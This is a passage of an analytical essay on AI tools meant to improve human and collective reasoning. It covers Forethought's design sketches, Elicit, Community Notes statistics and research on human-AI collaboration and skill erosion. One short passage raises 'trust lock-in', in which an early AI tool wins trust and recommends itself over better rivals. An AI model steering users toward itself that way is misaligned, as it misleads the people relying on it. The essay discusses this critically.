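If L is 50 and p is 10 per cent, the expected loss is only 5, so lying is the better strategy. A tool that raises p to 30 per cent raises the expected loss to 15, and honesty becomes the better strategy. But if voters hardly care and L is only 8, lying is still better even when discovery is certain.

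Tools that detect lies may therefore work best where reputation already matters, such as in science or finance. They could also increase the penalty for lying, because a visible record would make people doubt the politician's next statement too. Forethought thinks new technology creates a period in which a society could settle into either state, so it matters which tools people adopt early. It also says AI could make things much worse. In later work on AI and epistemics, it argues that feedback loops could easily push society in either direction.

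Forethought argues that honesty would reduce existential risk in two main ways. It would make it harder for people who want to seize power to manipulate everyone else, and it could help society see which actions risked a catastrophe. The second benefit requires more than honesty, though, because a company can sincerely believe that its dangerous product is safe.

### The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship

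The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran a fellowship for about 30 people from 14 July to 3 October 2025, with a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The foundation described it as a cross between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows would choose a problem, build a prototype and present it to possible funders, and the foundation offered to help some of them start new organisations.

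FLF reasoned much as Douglas did. It feared that leaders would misunderstand a fast-moving situation or fail to act together, and it hoped that AI tools could calm a race between competitors. Twelve weeks is enough to make a prototype and find out whether anyone likes it, but the history of NLS and Quantum Country suggests that it is probably too short to learn whether a tool changes how people reason.

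Two FLF employees, Goldhaber and Sourbut, published their own design in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* (December 2025). They propose an "epistemic stack", a set of shared layers that other people could build on. The lowest layer would record observations and where they came from. Above it, software would connect claims to their evidence and to the arguments against them. Readers, or apps working for them, would decide whom to trust only at the top layer.

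If the system keeps trust separate instead of building in a single reliability score, two people who disagree about whether to trust a newspaper could still use the same record of what it reported and who challenged it. Goldhaber and Sourbut don't expect most readers to trace claims themselves often. They think it would be enough for everyone to know that everyone else's AI assistant could do so.

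Sourbut then helped to publicise Forethought's work. In *Some tools for collective epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) invited readers to start building the tools. Sourbut also discussed the subject in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)* (2026).

### Old designs and new ones

Three of Forethought's proposals closely resemble older ideas. Provenance tracing is similar to the linked arguments in Engelbart's story, and "community notes for everything" is similar to the fact forums that Drexler wanted. "Deep briefing" is a research assistant that would do much of the preparation Licklider complained about.

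| Older design | Newer design | What they share | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart's linked arguments | Provenance tracing | Readers can follow a claim back to its grounds or forward to whatever depends on it | Software finds the links in other people's documents and rates the sources |
| Drexler's fact forums | Community notes for everything | A statement needs support from people who usually disagree | AI drafts short notes, and ordinary readers judge them instead of an expert panel |
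| Licklider's clerical work | Deep briefing | The computer prepares the material and a person decides | The software also interprets evidence and suggests what to do |

In Engelbart's story, the people writing an argument mostly made the links themselves. Automatic tracing would save them this tedious work and could cover millions of documents whose writers never thought about links. But a writer usually knows why she believes her argument, while software that reads her article later might find a supporting study she had never heard of. That study could still help a reader decide whether her conclusion is true, but linking to it would give the wrong account of how she reached it.

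On the social network X, users can write community notes that correct a post or add context to it. A note appears with the post only if many readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. By late 2025 bots were writing some of the notes, although people still had to approve them. Forethought wants similar notes across the internet. Software would predict whether readers would find a note helpful, so the note could appear before they voted. Forethought estimates that each note would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

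Kantrowitz's two scientists needed several weeks to agree on eleven statements about Love Canal. A community note is much faster because nobody cross-examines anyone. Readers only say whether the note helped them, so a false note that sounds reasonable to both sides could pass, and a true one that embarrasses one side could fail. Predicting readers' votes would repeat these mistakes faster. For technical questions about AI, where most readers can't judge the evidence, an expert forum may still work better.

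Deep briefing would automate much more than Licklider's plotting of graphs. Forethought's *Design Sketches* for angels-on-the-shoulder (2026) describes software that first asks the user about her decision and, if given access, reads her email for background. It then looks for similar past cases, works out what the people involved want, generates options and searches for their weaknesses. The user gets a short brief, and can expand any part of it or repeat the analysis with different assumptions.

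Forethought gives the software much of the work that Licklider reserved for people, but leaves the final decision to the user. This is partly because it worries that people could gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions. It also expects the software to perform poorly when important facts are hard to put into words or a case is unusual, and a user who doesn't know the subject may not notice when it does.

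### Who cites the older tradition?

These similarities count as rediscoveries by the citation test. The main text of Forethought's overview doesn't mention Engelbart, Licklider, Nielsen or Matuschak, and neither do its sketches for collective epistemics and strategic awareness. Douglas's post and Finnveden's list of previous work don't mention them either. One reader told Douglas that the broader subject was "tech for thinking/coordination" and recommended the essay *Tech for Thinking*, but nobody in the discussion mentioned work from the 1960s.

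The closest match to Matuschak and Nielsen's work is Forethought's personalised tutor, which would teach short lessons at intervals and regularly reassess what the user knows. Forethought mentions neither of them when describing the tutor. Goldhaber and Sourbut mention Wikipedia and a scientific reform movement called Nanopublications, but not Engelbart's linked statements or Drexler's hypertext.

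The newer writers do draw on each other. Forethought thanks Douglas, Finnveden, Goldhaber and more than a dozen others for comments on its sketches, none of them from the older tradition. Sourbut has called cyborgism a close relative of this work. The group is so small that one well-read colleague could have passed on an idea from Engelbart to everyone without anybody citing it.

However, Goldhaber and Sourbut say they have a long list of "cautionary tales" about earlier epistemic projects that were too ambitious or too early. They think the biggest challenge is probably getting people to use the tools.

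## Which lessons about users and adoption do the agendas take up?

Forethought shares Goldhaber and Sourbut's worry about getting people to use the tools. It thinks tools for collective epistemics would be most valuable if they reached a lot of people, but admits that most people won't care enough to seek them out. Developers could get around this by building the tools into social networks and web browsers. They could also aim the tools at experts, who would pass on the benefits. Almost everybody uses weather forecasts, for example, even though hardly anybody looks at the satellite data behind them.

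This is a more realistic starting point than Engelbart had in 1968. But the main text of the new adoption advice doesn't credit Engelbart, Grudin, or Matuschak and Nielsen, so none of the lessons below counts as inherited from them. A footnote in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* comes closest, by referring to Drexler's use of the term "structured transparency", but that idea is about checking on people without exposing their secrets and has little to do with finding users.

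### Building inside serious work

Matuschak and Nielsen thought good tools usually came from people doing original work on serious problems. Forethought gives similar advice about more ordinary work. It suggests that developers of briefing software first build a useful tool for their own team, one that reads the team's documents and messages and prepares a brief for a meeting. For scenario planning, it recommends working with people who already do it to find out which parts are worth automating.

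Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, wanted developers to stay in close contact with users so that their tools would "fill real needs". Finnveden also wanted some of them to work inside AI companies, whose staff will make many of the decisions that matter most. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) tells people who work on existential risk to look for parts of their jobs to automate, starting with tasks that come up often and have clear inputs and outputs.

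This lesson is rediscovered, but the sketches don't follow it very closely. Most of them describe a technology first and suggest possible users at the end. Sourbut recommends that builders first ask which human reasoning activities are in bad shape, then choose an audience large or influential enough to matter, and only then ask what software would help. Sourbut thinks people too often begin by asking what they can get an AI to do.

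A developer who wants to help a parliamentary committee will probably build something that summarises evidence if she starts from what language models do well. After watching the committee for a month, she may find that members read the evidence carefully but never check whether last year's witnesses were right. A list of past witnesses' predictions, sent out before each hearing, might then help more than a better summary.

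The lesson still applies, and AI systems that write code have made it easier to follow. But an analyst who builds her own tool may end up with one that suits only people like her, as Engelbart's programmers did.

### Users with an urgent problem

Forethought repeatedly advises builders to find "hair-on-fire" users, a startup term for people with a problem so pressing that they will put up with an imperfect product. One suggestion is a plugin that would flag ambiguous phrases for writers who are afraid of being misread. Another is to assess the reliability of companies' statements and sell the results to finance firms that trade on them. Forethought also mentions law and healthcare, where organisations might pay to avoid expensive mistakes.

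Forethought combines this with advice to do market research, and it acknowledges that too few people may care strongly about provenance tracing for the tool to spread widely. Forethought has rediscovered this lesson too, and its version is more practical than Engelbart's plan to have a second group study outside users later. The advice would also have helped Arbital's founders.

The people with the most urgent problems may have little influence over whether AI causes a catastrophe. A finance firm knows at once when a false statement costs it money, but a minister who underestimates a danger feels no urgency because she doesn't know she is wrong. Forethought notices this problem with software that would help people reflect on their own thinking. It says those who would gain most may be among the least likely to adopt such software, and specifically mentions decision-makers in governments and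 AI laboratories.

Forethought suggests starting with a niche and expanding. That could work, but a company that depends on its first customers will tend to build what they ask for next. One example is Elicit, a research assistant that began at a safety-motivated nonprofit.

### From Ought to Elicit

The nonprofit was Ought, co-founded by the researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller. It wanted to make AI helpful with questions whose answers people can't easily check. In its early experiments, people stood in for the AI. Ought divided a problem into small pieces, gave each piece to someone who saw little of the rest, and combined the results. If difficult reasoning could be broken up like this, people could inspect the steps of an AI's work instead of having to trust its conclusion.

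Elicit started as a forecasting tool. In 2020 people on LessWrong used it to draw and compare their estimates of when AI would match human abilities, so its early users included many of the people Ought most wanted to help. Ought then rebuilt Elicit around language models, and it now finds research papers and extracts their findings into a table. In September 2023 Elicit became a separate company with $9 million from investors. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders.

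Elicit's typical user is now a researcher reviewing the literature, often in medicine or another empirical science. These researchers have a pressing problem, because a systematic review, which tries to find and assess every study on a question, can require a team to screen thousands of abstracts. Users benefit straight away and can check an extracted result against the paper. Elicit therefore fits the advice about users very well, and it has lasted longer than most of the tools in this history.

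Ought's original aim survived only in part. Elicit still divides the work into steps that a user can inspect, such as searching, screening and extracting data. But Ought's leaders also hoped to show that systems built this way could compete with systems trained only on the quality of their results. AI companies have since trained their strongest reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, so Elicit doesn't seem to have changed the industry's direction.

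It is also hard to see how faster reviews of drug trials would make a catastrophe from AI much less likely. Finnveden doesn't mention Elicit when discussing which projects are worth starting, but gives automated reviews of randomised medical trials as an example of a project that is too narrow. That may be a little harsh, since a company with paying customers can improve its software for years, and people who study AI policy can use it too. Still, Ought followed demand to users who mostly have concerns other than AI risk. Forethought thanks Stuhlmüller for comments on its sketches, so it could have learned about Ought's experience directly from him.

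### Who does the work and who benefits

Grudin found that shared software fails when the people who must do extra work aren't the ones who gain. Forethought makes a similar point in its advice on selling forecasting tools to organisations. It says that a tool must benefit both the organisation and a particular person or group inside it, who will have to risk their reputation and resources to get it adopted. It advises builders to work out who these "internal champions" might be and what they would need.

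This is only a partial rediscovery, because Grudin's meeting scheduler failed even though it had a champion, the manager who wanted it. A forecasting system could fail in the same way if its champion enjoyed the reports but the analysts had to write the questions, enter the results and have their own mistakes recorded.

AI can do much of this labour, such as finding links or drafting a note, without anyone's help, but people still have to judge whether the result is any good. For example, Forethought's proposed recommendation system would ask users several days later whether an article had been worth reading. Forethought recognises that this could be annoying and asks how to make it fun. Community Notes relies on volunteers for a similar kind of judgement, and its experience shows that getting enough of it is hard.

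### Community Notes

Community Notes, which X fully launched in October 2022, is the best existing example of reaching people through a platform. Readers don't have to install or look for anything. Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees a note only if volunteers who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

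The algorithm does this by estimating why each person gave each rating. In simplified form, the model is

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating, i(u) is how generous rater u tends to be, and i(n) is the helpfulness of note n. f(u) and f(n) represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the algorithm infers from patterns in the ratings. If f(u) and f(n) have the same sign, the rater probably likes the note partly because it fits her viewpoint. The algorithm ranks notes by i(n), the part of their appeal that viewpoint doesn't explain.

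Suppose that μ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. If ninety people from the +1 side rate a note helpful and ten from the −1 side rate it unhelpful, the model fits these ratings exactly with f(n) = 0.5 and i(n) = 0.1, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. If 70 per cent of each side rate a second note helpful, it gets f(n) = 0 and i(n) = 0.3. The second note ranks higher because its i(n) is higher, even though only 70 per cent of raters liked it and 90 per cent liked the first.

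This makes it difficult for one side to win by outnumbering the other, but it also means that most notes never appear. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes by people with notes by a language model in a field test on X. About 18 per cent of the human notes and 13 per cent of the AI notes reached helpful status. Raters agreed that 4 per cent of the human notes and 1 per cent of the AI notes were unhelpful. The other 78 per cent of human notes and 86 per cent of AI notes had no verdict.

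The successful human notes took a median of 5.9 hours to reach helpful status, and the AI notes took 7.4. Both are long delays for a post that people mostly read on the day it appears. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because it submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. Even so, the AI had a higher success rate than about 85 per cent of individual human writers.

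*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers helped increase the number of Community Notes shown by 86 per cent. Most of the AI writers' successful notes were on posts for which no person had proposed one. People still did well on subjects that changed quickly or needed subtle judgement.

The number of ratings has not kept up with the number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes rose by 59 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. These figures imply that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3 per cent (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

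Volunteers also seem to avoid the posts that are hardest to check. In *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), the easiest posts to check had a 9.3 per cent chance of getting a note, and the hardest had a 5 per cent chance. Readers may need help most with claims that are hard to check.

Grudin's disparity explains this fairly well. Raters do unpaid work that mainly benefits readers, and AI has automated the writing of notes but, by design, not the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and AI should write notes but only people should rate them. If X let AI rate notes too, a note would no longer show that people who usually disagree had agreed about it. A compromise is to use AI to choose which notes deserve the raters' attention. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes one such scheme, in which a language model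 combines existing notes into several candidates and a simulated jury picks the best. Contributors rated the results as significantly more helpful than the best human notes.

The evidence is discouraging for Forethought's hope that such tools will make people more honest. *Community-based fact-checking* compared people whose misleading posts had received a public note with similar people whose notes had stayed hidden, and found no detectable reduction in the first group's later misleading posts. The study could have missed a small effect, and a note can still help the people who read it. Forethought's own reasoning would also predict this result when lies rarely have consequences. If even the easiest posts to check have less than a one in ten chance of getting a note, a dishonest person has little reason to change. A tool that showed someone's whole record might work better, but nobody has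 tested one on that scale.

A tool that runs on a platform also depends on the owner's willingness to keep it, and Forethought expects companies funded by advertising to resist tools that draw attention away from their feeds. One alternative is to reuse the notes elsewhere. *Community Notes Across Platforms* looked for posts on Bluesky, another social network, that made the same claims as posts with notes on X. Bluesky could have shown the note immediately on posts that appeared after it was written, but would have had to add it later to the rest.

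### Changing how people work

Engelbart thought a new tool would achieve little unless people also changed their concepts, methods and skills. This lesson is largely absent from the agendas. Forethought mostly recommends the reverse, putting tools into email, shared documents and chat programs so that users don't have to adopt anything new.

There are a few exceptions. Forethought suggests classroom software that would teach critical thinking by pointing out rhetorical tricks. It also advises people to redesign their work with standard templates and clear documentation, but only to make the work easier to automate. Engelbart wanted new methods to improve their users' thinking.

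Much of the training that NLS required is now unnecessary, because people can tell a computer what they want in ordinary language. But they still need to know what to do with the answer. Suppose an AI forecaster tells a manager there is a 30 per cent chance of losing a supplier, which would cost the company $10 million. The expected loss is $3 million and a backup would cost $1 million, so she should pay for the backup. If she reads "30 per cent" as "probably not" and does nothing, the forecast hasn't helped her, even though it was accurate.

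Finnveden has a plausible explanation for why careful forecasting never spread widely among people. Assigning probabilities and keeping score help, but not enough for an outsider to beat someone with experience in a profession, and professions change slowly. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because AI developers already measure everything numerically, and because AI will eventually have many other advantages over human experts. This explains why organisations might buy an AI forecaster, but not why a manager would learn to use it well.

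Research on Community Notes suggests that changing how people work can improve results even without a more powerful tool. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* describes a study in which pairs wrote more helpful notes than individuals did. In another study, with more than 800 participants, people who received critical feedback from a language model were more likely to write good notes.

### Paying for what markets neglect

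Matuschak and Nielsen argued that companies underinvest in new tools for thought because competitors can copy them. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about some tools, mainly by considering who would pay for them. It expects businesses to buy software that makes negotiation or arbitration cheaper, but is less optimistic about governments and international diplomacy, where commercial incentives are weaker. It thinks philanthropists or governments should help pay for systems that confidentially monitor agreements, because these may need a large investment up front and their benefits would be spread widely.

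This lesson reappears in the agendas, along with an argument about timing. Forethought accepts that the market will eventually supply most valuable tools. Extra money might speed up an obviously profitable tool by only a few weeks or months, but a neglected tool by many months or even years. That could be enough for a protective tool to arrive before the danger it is meant for.

Funding so far is modest. The Future of Life Foundation's twelve-week stipends for about 30 fellows would have totaled between $750,000 and $1.5 million. Stipends that short pay for prototypes, but a system like NLS needed sponsors for about fourteen years. Several of the projects have continued, some with the foundation's support.

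This advice conflicts with the advice about urgent users. If finance firms are desperate to know which companies make reliable statements, somebody will probably sell them that information without a grant. A funder who wants to follow both pieces of advice should look for people who badly need a tool but can't pay much for it, such as local journalists, or fund a free public version of a tool that businesses buy.

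### Motive and emotion

Matuschak and Nielsen wanted inventors to take feelings seriously, but Forethought treats them mainly as a question of presentation. It worries that an assistant that warns people about their decisions will seem paternalistic, and suggests describing its job as "catching silly mistakes" rather than improving human judgement. It also proposes public leaderboards so that commentators take pride in being trustworthy. Forethought has partly rediscovered Matuschak and Nielsen's point, since pride might well motivate a commentator for years. But a better description won't keep people using a tool they find tiresome.

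*AI for Cultural Enlightenment*, a 2026 talk at the London Initiative for Safe AI, argues that the agendas neglect the social and psychological side of adoption. People often want to see others use something before they try it. They also need some humility, and enough security to admit uncertainty, before they will take advice from a machine. And they need fairly good standards of reasoning to recognise that a tool would improve their reasoning, a circular problem that Forethought has also discussed.

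An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much adoption can depend on other people's behaviour. In an office of ten, one person will try a new tool unprompted, another will try it once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on, until everybody uses it. If the second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues, adoption stops at one person, even though the tool and the other nine people are the same. A developer who saw only the result might conclude that nobody wanted the tool.

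The speaker proposes changing cultural norms broadly, with help from AI tools that benefit from those norms in turn. The criticism is persuasive, but the remedy looks slow, and the speaker did not propose achieving it by 2027. Builders can apply part of the idea sooner by introducing a tool to a whole team at once, so nobody has to be the first to use it.

### Parts that work on their own

Forethought thinks provenance tracing makes most sense at scale, so it could have the same problem as Arbital's sequences of explanations. Until provenance tracing reached that scale, builders would get only weak feedback about which design choices were good.

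Suppose a database covers half of all sources, chosen at random. A reader who follows a claim back through five sources would find all five only 3 per cent of the time, because 0.5⁵ is about 0.03. With 90 per cent coverage, she would find all five 59 per cent of the time. Early users would mostly see failures, so their complaints would be weak evidence of how they would like the finished system.

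Forethought's solution is to build the parts that are useful alone and keep them compatible with each other. One is a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. This needs only the two documents, so it could help its first user immediately. Another is a version of Wikipedia or a large collection of papers that records where each claim came from. Forethought thinks people could still do useful design work in advance even if no part attracts users.

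The agendas have rediscovered this lesson more fully than the other six. It still applies, but the history of the mouse suggests that builders should choose parts that serve the original purpose even if nobody adopts the rest. The citation button is one such part, because it catches misrepresented research whether or not anybody builds the larger database.

Some tools can't start small in this way. Forethought expects people to switch off an assistant that interrupts them with bad warnings, so the assistant may have to be very reliable before many people want it.

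### When software becomes cheap

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that these questions about users will become more important. Two years earlier, the main limit on epistemic tools was the quality of AI models. Forethought now thinks many useful tools could work with existing models, and that the larger problem is that nobody has put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over more of that effort, Forethought expects the remaining limits to be computing power, the difficulty of telling whether a tool's answers are true, and whether people adopt and trust the right tools. Community Notes is consistent with this, since AI writers greatly increased the number of notes but not the number of willing raters.

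Forethought recommends getting some tools into use before they are very good, so that people become familiar with them and builders learn from real use. One risk is what Forethought calls trust lock-in, in which a mediocre early tool wins people's trust, recommends itself over its rivals, and becomes very hard to replace.

Someone who relies on a tool to decide what to trust may also ask it about its competitors, and so may not notice when one of them is better. A designer stuck with Adobe's Illustrator can still see that another program is better. Forethought considered whether careful builders should hold back because of this risk, and decided they shouldn't, since some tool will be first anyway. It wants outsiders to be able to inspect how the tools work and measure how they behave. That seems right, though it helps only if users pay attention to the findings.

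### How the agendas could reply

Forethought calls its proposals "just early sketches" and expects the best technologies to look different in some cases. It hopes to encourage people to build things, and at least one person has responded. *Expanding EA's AI builder community* describes rereading Forethought's 2025 article before a conference and then starting to work full-time on finding more people who can make prototypes quickly and put them in front of users. Sketches also influence which projects people start, so although it would be unreasonable to expect user studies from an invitation like this, a page on earlier attempts would help and take little work. For example, people who want to add notes to the whole web would benefit from knowing that CritLink was an attempt at this in the 1990s and that Hypothesis, a later annotation service, is still far from being a normal part of reading.

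Forethought could also say that time is too short for year-long trials of everything. This is a good reason to drop some of Engelbart's programme, especially the years of training, but not to ignore the advice about users, which mostly saves time. A few weeks spent asking people to write explanations might have saved Arbital's founders much of the next two years.

Another reply is that the old lessons rest on very few cases. NLS was one system that suffered several misfortunes at once, Quantum Country mainly covered one subject, and the evidence about why people left Roam is mostly opinion. Grudin had several products to compare, but all were office software from the 1980s. A builder can't predict from these cases which new tool will succeed, but can use them to decide what to find out first, such as who will do the rating.

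Elicit and Community Notes are two more cases, but both are well known partly because they survived. A fairer test would include epistemic tools that people built recently and then abandoned. Goldhaber and Sourbut's list of cautionary tales would be a good place to start.

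## Should AI extend human thinking or do the thinking instead?

Most of the older advice about users assumes that a person will do the thinking and the software will help. Builders can no longer assume this, because AI can now answer many questions that earlier tools only helped people think about.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) distinguishes two uses of a computer. In "cognitive outsourcing", a person gives the computer a problem and gets back an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go. In "cognitive transformation", the computer gives people new concepts and operations to think with. Descartes did this without a computer in 1637, when he showed how to express geometry in algebra. Mathematicians could then apply his method to problems he had never seen. Carter and Nielsen hoped AI would help people invent such concepts more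 often.

### A tool for making letters bolder

Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. Suppose a designer has drawn a capital A and wants a bold version. If she simply thickens every line, the enclosed space at the top fills with ink. Professional designers avoid this by moving the bar down and thickening the inside of the strokes more slowly than the outside. They know many other rules like this, and writing them all into a program would take an immense amount of work.

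The font tool learns the rules from examples:

1. A neural network trains on more than 50,000 fonts. It learns to draw a letter of 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels from only 40 numbers, so changing those numbers changes the font.
2. The user chooses some bold fonts and some ordinary ones, and the software averages the 40 numbers for each group.
3. The software subtracts the ordinary average from the bold average. Carter and Nielsen call the result the "bolding vector".
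4. To make a new font bolder, the software adds some of this vector to the font's own numbers, and the network draws the result.

In simplified form, the calculation is

new font = old font + a × (bold average − ordinary average)

where a controls how bold the result is. If there were only two numbers instead of 40, and bold fonts averaged (0.8, 0.3) and ordinary ones (0.2, 0.1), the bolding vector would be (0.6, 0.2). With a at one half, a font at (0.1, 0.5) would move to (0.4, 0.6).

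The software lowers the bar of the A without explicit instructions, because the bold fonts it learned from have lower bars. Users can also make their own controls. For example, they can make a control for serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters) by dragging five to ten fonts with serifs into one box and five to ten without them into another. Carter and Nielsen hoped that people would come to think in terms of these operations, as experienced Photoshop users think about applying its "clone stamp".

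The results were crude. Many fonts lost the tail of the capital Q, and heavy bolding made the edges rough. The method can also learn accidental patterns. When another researcher made a similar vector for adding smiles to pictures of faces, it also made the faces look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures.

### Who learns the rule?

Bret Victor, who designs new kinds of computer interface, read a draft of the essay and disagreed with much of it. In an email to Carter and Nielsen, Victor (2017) asked whether the tool gave its user the bold font or knowledge of the principle behind it. He argued that a tool augments someone's intelligence only if they understand the subject better after using it, and proposed the test "does it grow the person?" He quoted the computer scientist Alan Kay, who compared a bicycle, which amplifies its rider's muscles, with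 a car, which lets them wither.

This is a good objection, because someone could use the bolding control for a year without noticing that the bar of the A moves. Carter and Nielsen accepted in the published essay that the principle was only implicit in the model, and said a better tool would show it to the user.

But Victor's test may be too strict if we apply it to each operation. A spreadsheet doesn't teach anyone to add, yet it can help a bank employee understand a loan. A designer who spends less time on bolding might likewise learn more about what makes a page readable. Carter and Nielsen didn't test whether people who used the font tool gained this kind of understanding, so the example shows how AI could supply new operations but not that people think better with them.

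New ways of thinking can also be hard to accept. Carter and Nielsen describe a 1948 workshop where the physicist Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of how light and matter interact. The diagrams mystified the audience, which preferred Julian Schwinger's more conventional algebra. Physicists later found that the two methods were mathematically equivalent but that Feynman's was more powerful. A company testing both on new users at the time would probably have chosen Schwinger's.

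### Software that digests the notes

Gwern wanted to keep people from abandoning note-taking apps by having the software do the work for them. It would "metabolize & digest" information, looking for connections between notes without waiting for anyone to record them. It would also suggest corrections and updates, which users could approve in batches, as they accept or reject a spellchecker's suggestions. Gwern thinks developers would have to design such a system from the beginning, because adding a panel of similar notes to an app like Roam would capture only a small part of the benefit.

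Having AI organise people's notes would help them straight away, without requiring them to learn an unfamiliar notation. Quick filing would also make notes worthwhile even for people who rarely reuse them. But users would probably lose much of what they learn by organising notes themselves.

Approving changes in batches also takes more judgement than it seems. Suppose the software suggests 200 changes and 2 per cent of them are wrong. A user who accepts everything adds four errors to her notes. Checking each suggestion for ten seconds would take her 33 minutes, and she would still miss any error she doesn't know enough to recognise.

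Carter and Nielsen's approach has roughly the opposite strengths. A person who has learned a new concept can use it on other problems, even without the software, but somebody has to invent the concept and she has to learn it. The two approaches can also work together. Software that summarizes a historian's notes might reveal a pattern, which she could then look for in the next archive.

### When do people and AI do better together?

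Even someone who doesn't care about learning might hope that a person working with an AI system would do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

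People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, working together improved on the people's performance by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54.

One group of researchers used the same study design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI's help 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with its help 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at telling when the AI is wrong.

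A review is either real or fake, so a person who overrides the AI either corrects a mistake or makes one. The fall from 73 to 69 means that, in every 100 reviews, people introduced four more mistakes than they corrected. If they overrode the AI 20 times, for example, they were right 8 times and wrong 12. Overriding the AI on such a task helps only if more than half of the overrides are right.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They covered 420 papers and got a similar result. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because most experimenters hadn't tested the AI alone, so it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons.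 The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

Newer AI therefore doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, though experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

Another possibility is that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included experiments in which participants were told the correct answers as they went along. With this feedback, people and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone. Without it, they scored 0.17 below, though neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. When people had no feedback, explanations from the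 AI were associated with clearly worse results. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never learn the right answer can't find out that it misled them.

People and AI can also combine their answers without anyone deciding which to trust. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Pooled diagnoses from people and AI were more accurate than those of either alone, because the two made different mistakes. If three diagnosers are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time, but voting gains nothing if they all make the same mistakes. This method needs people who can still make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

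### Do people lose the skill?

The early evidence on learning was alarming. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared nearly 1,000 high-school students who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot, with a chatbot designed to guide them without giving the solution, or without AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that practice scores rose by 48 per cent with the unrestricted chatbot and 127 per cent with the guided one. In an exam without AI, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The guided chatbot had no such effect.

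Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of using AI. Participants worked on a series of fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent in a group that never had it.

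That comparison was unfair, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI had helped some weak participants to pass. They ran a second experiment that began with a short test, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the group without AI 77 per cent. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the group without AI. The participants' pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so some may have stopped trying once the help disappeared.

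In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz and weren't significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which matters because programmers need that skill to check an AI's code. According to Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, the participants who learned more had asked the AI for explanations, or had asked it about concepts while writing the code themselves.

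Studies of AI use in ordinary life are harder to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites research on doctors who examine the bowel for growths called adenomas. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their hospitals introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, but other things may have changed over the same period. *越会用AI的人，学习能力退化得越快* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes a study of 26,811 pupils. Those who used AI improved their homework scores by 18 per cent but did 20 per cent worse than other pupils in exams. The pupils chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

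Evidence about critical thinking is weaker still. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and technology students in North America for *Thinking Less, Trusting More*. Students who trusted AI and routinely used it reported less reflection and critical thinking in their coursework. That could mean AI makes students think less, or that students who don't want to think about an assignment are more likely to use AI.

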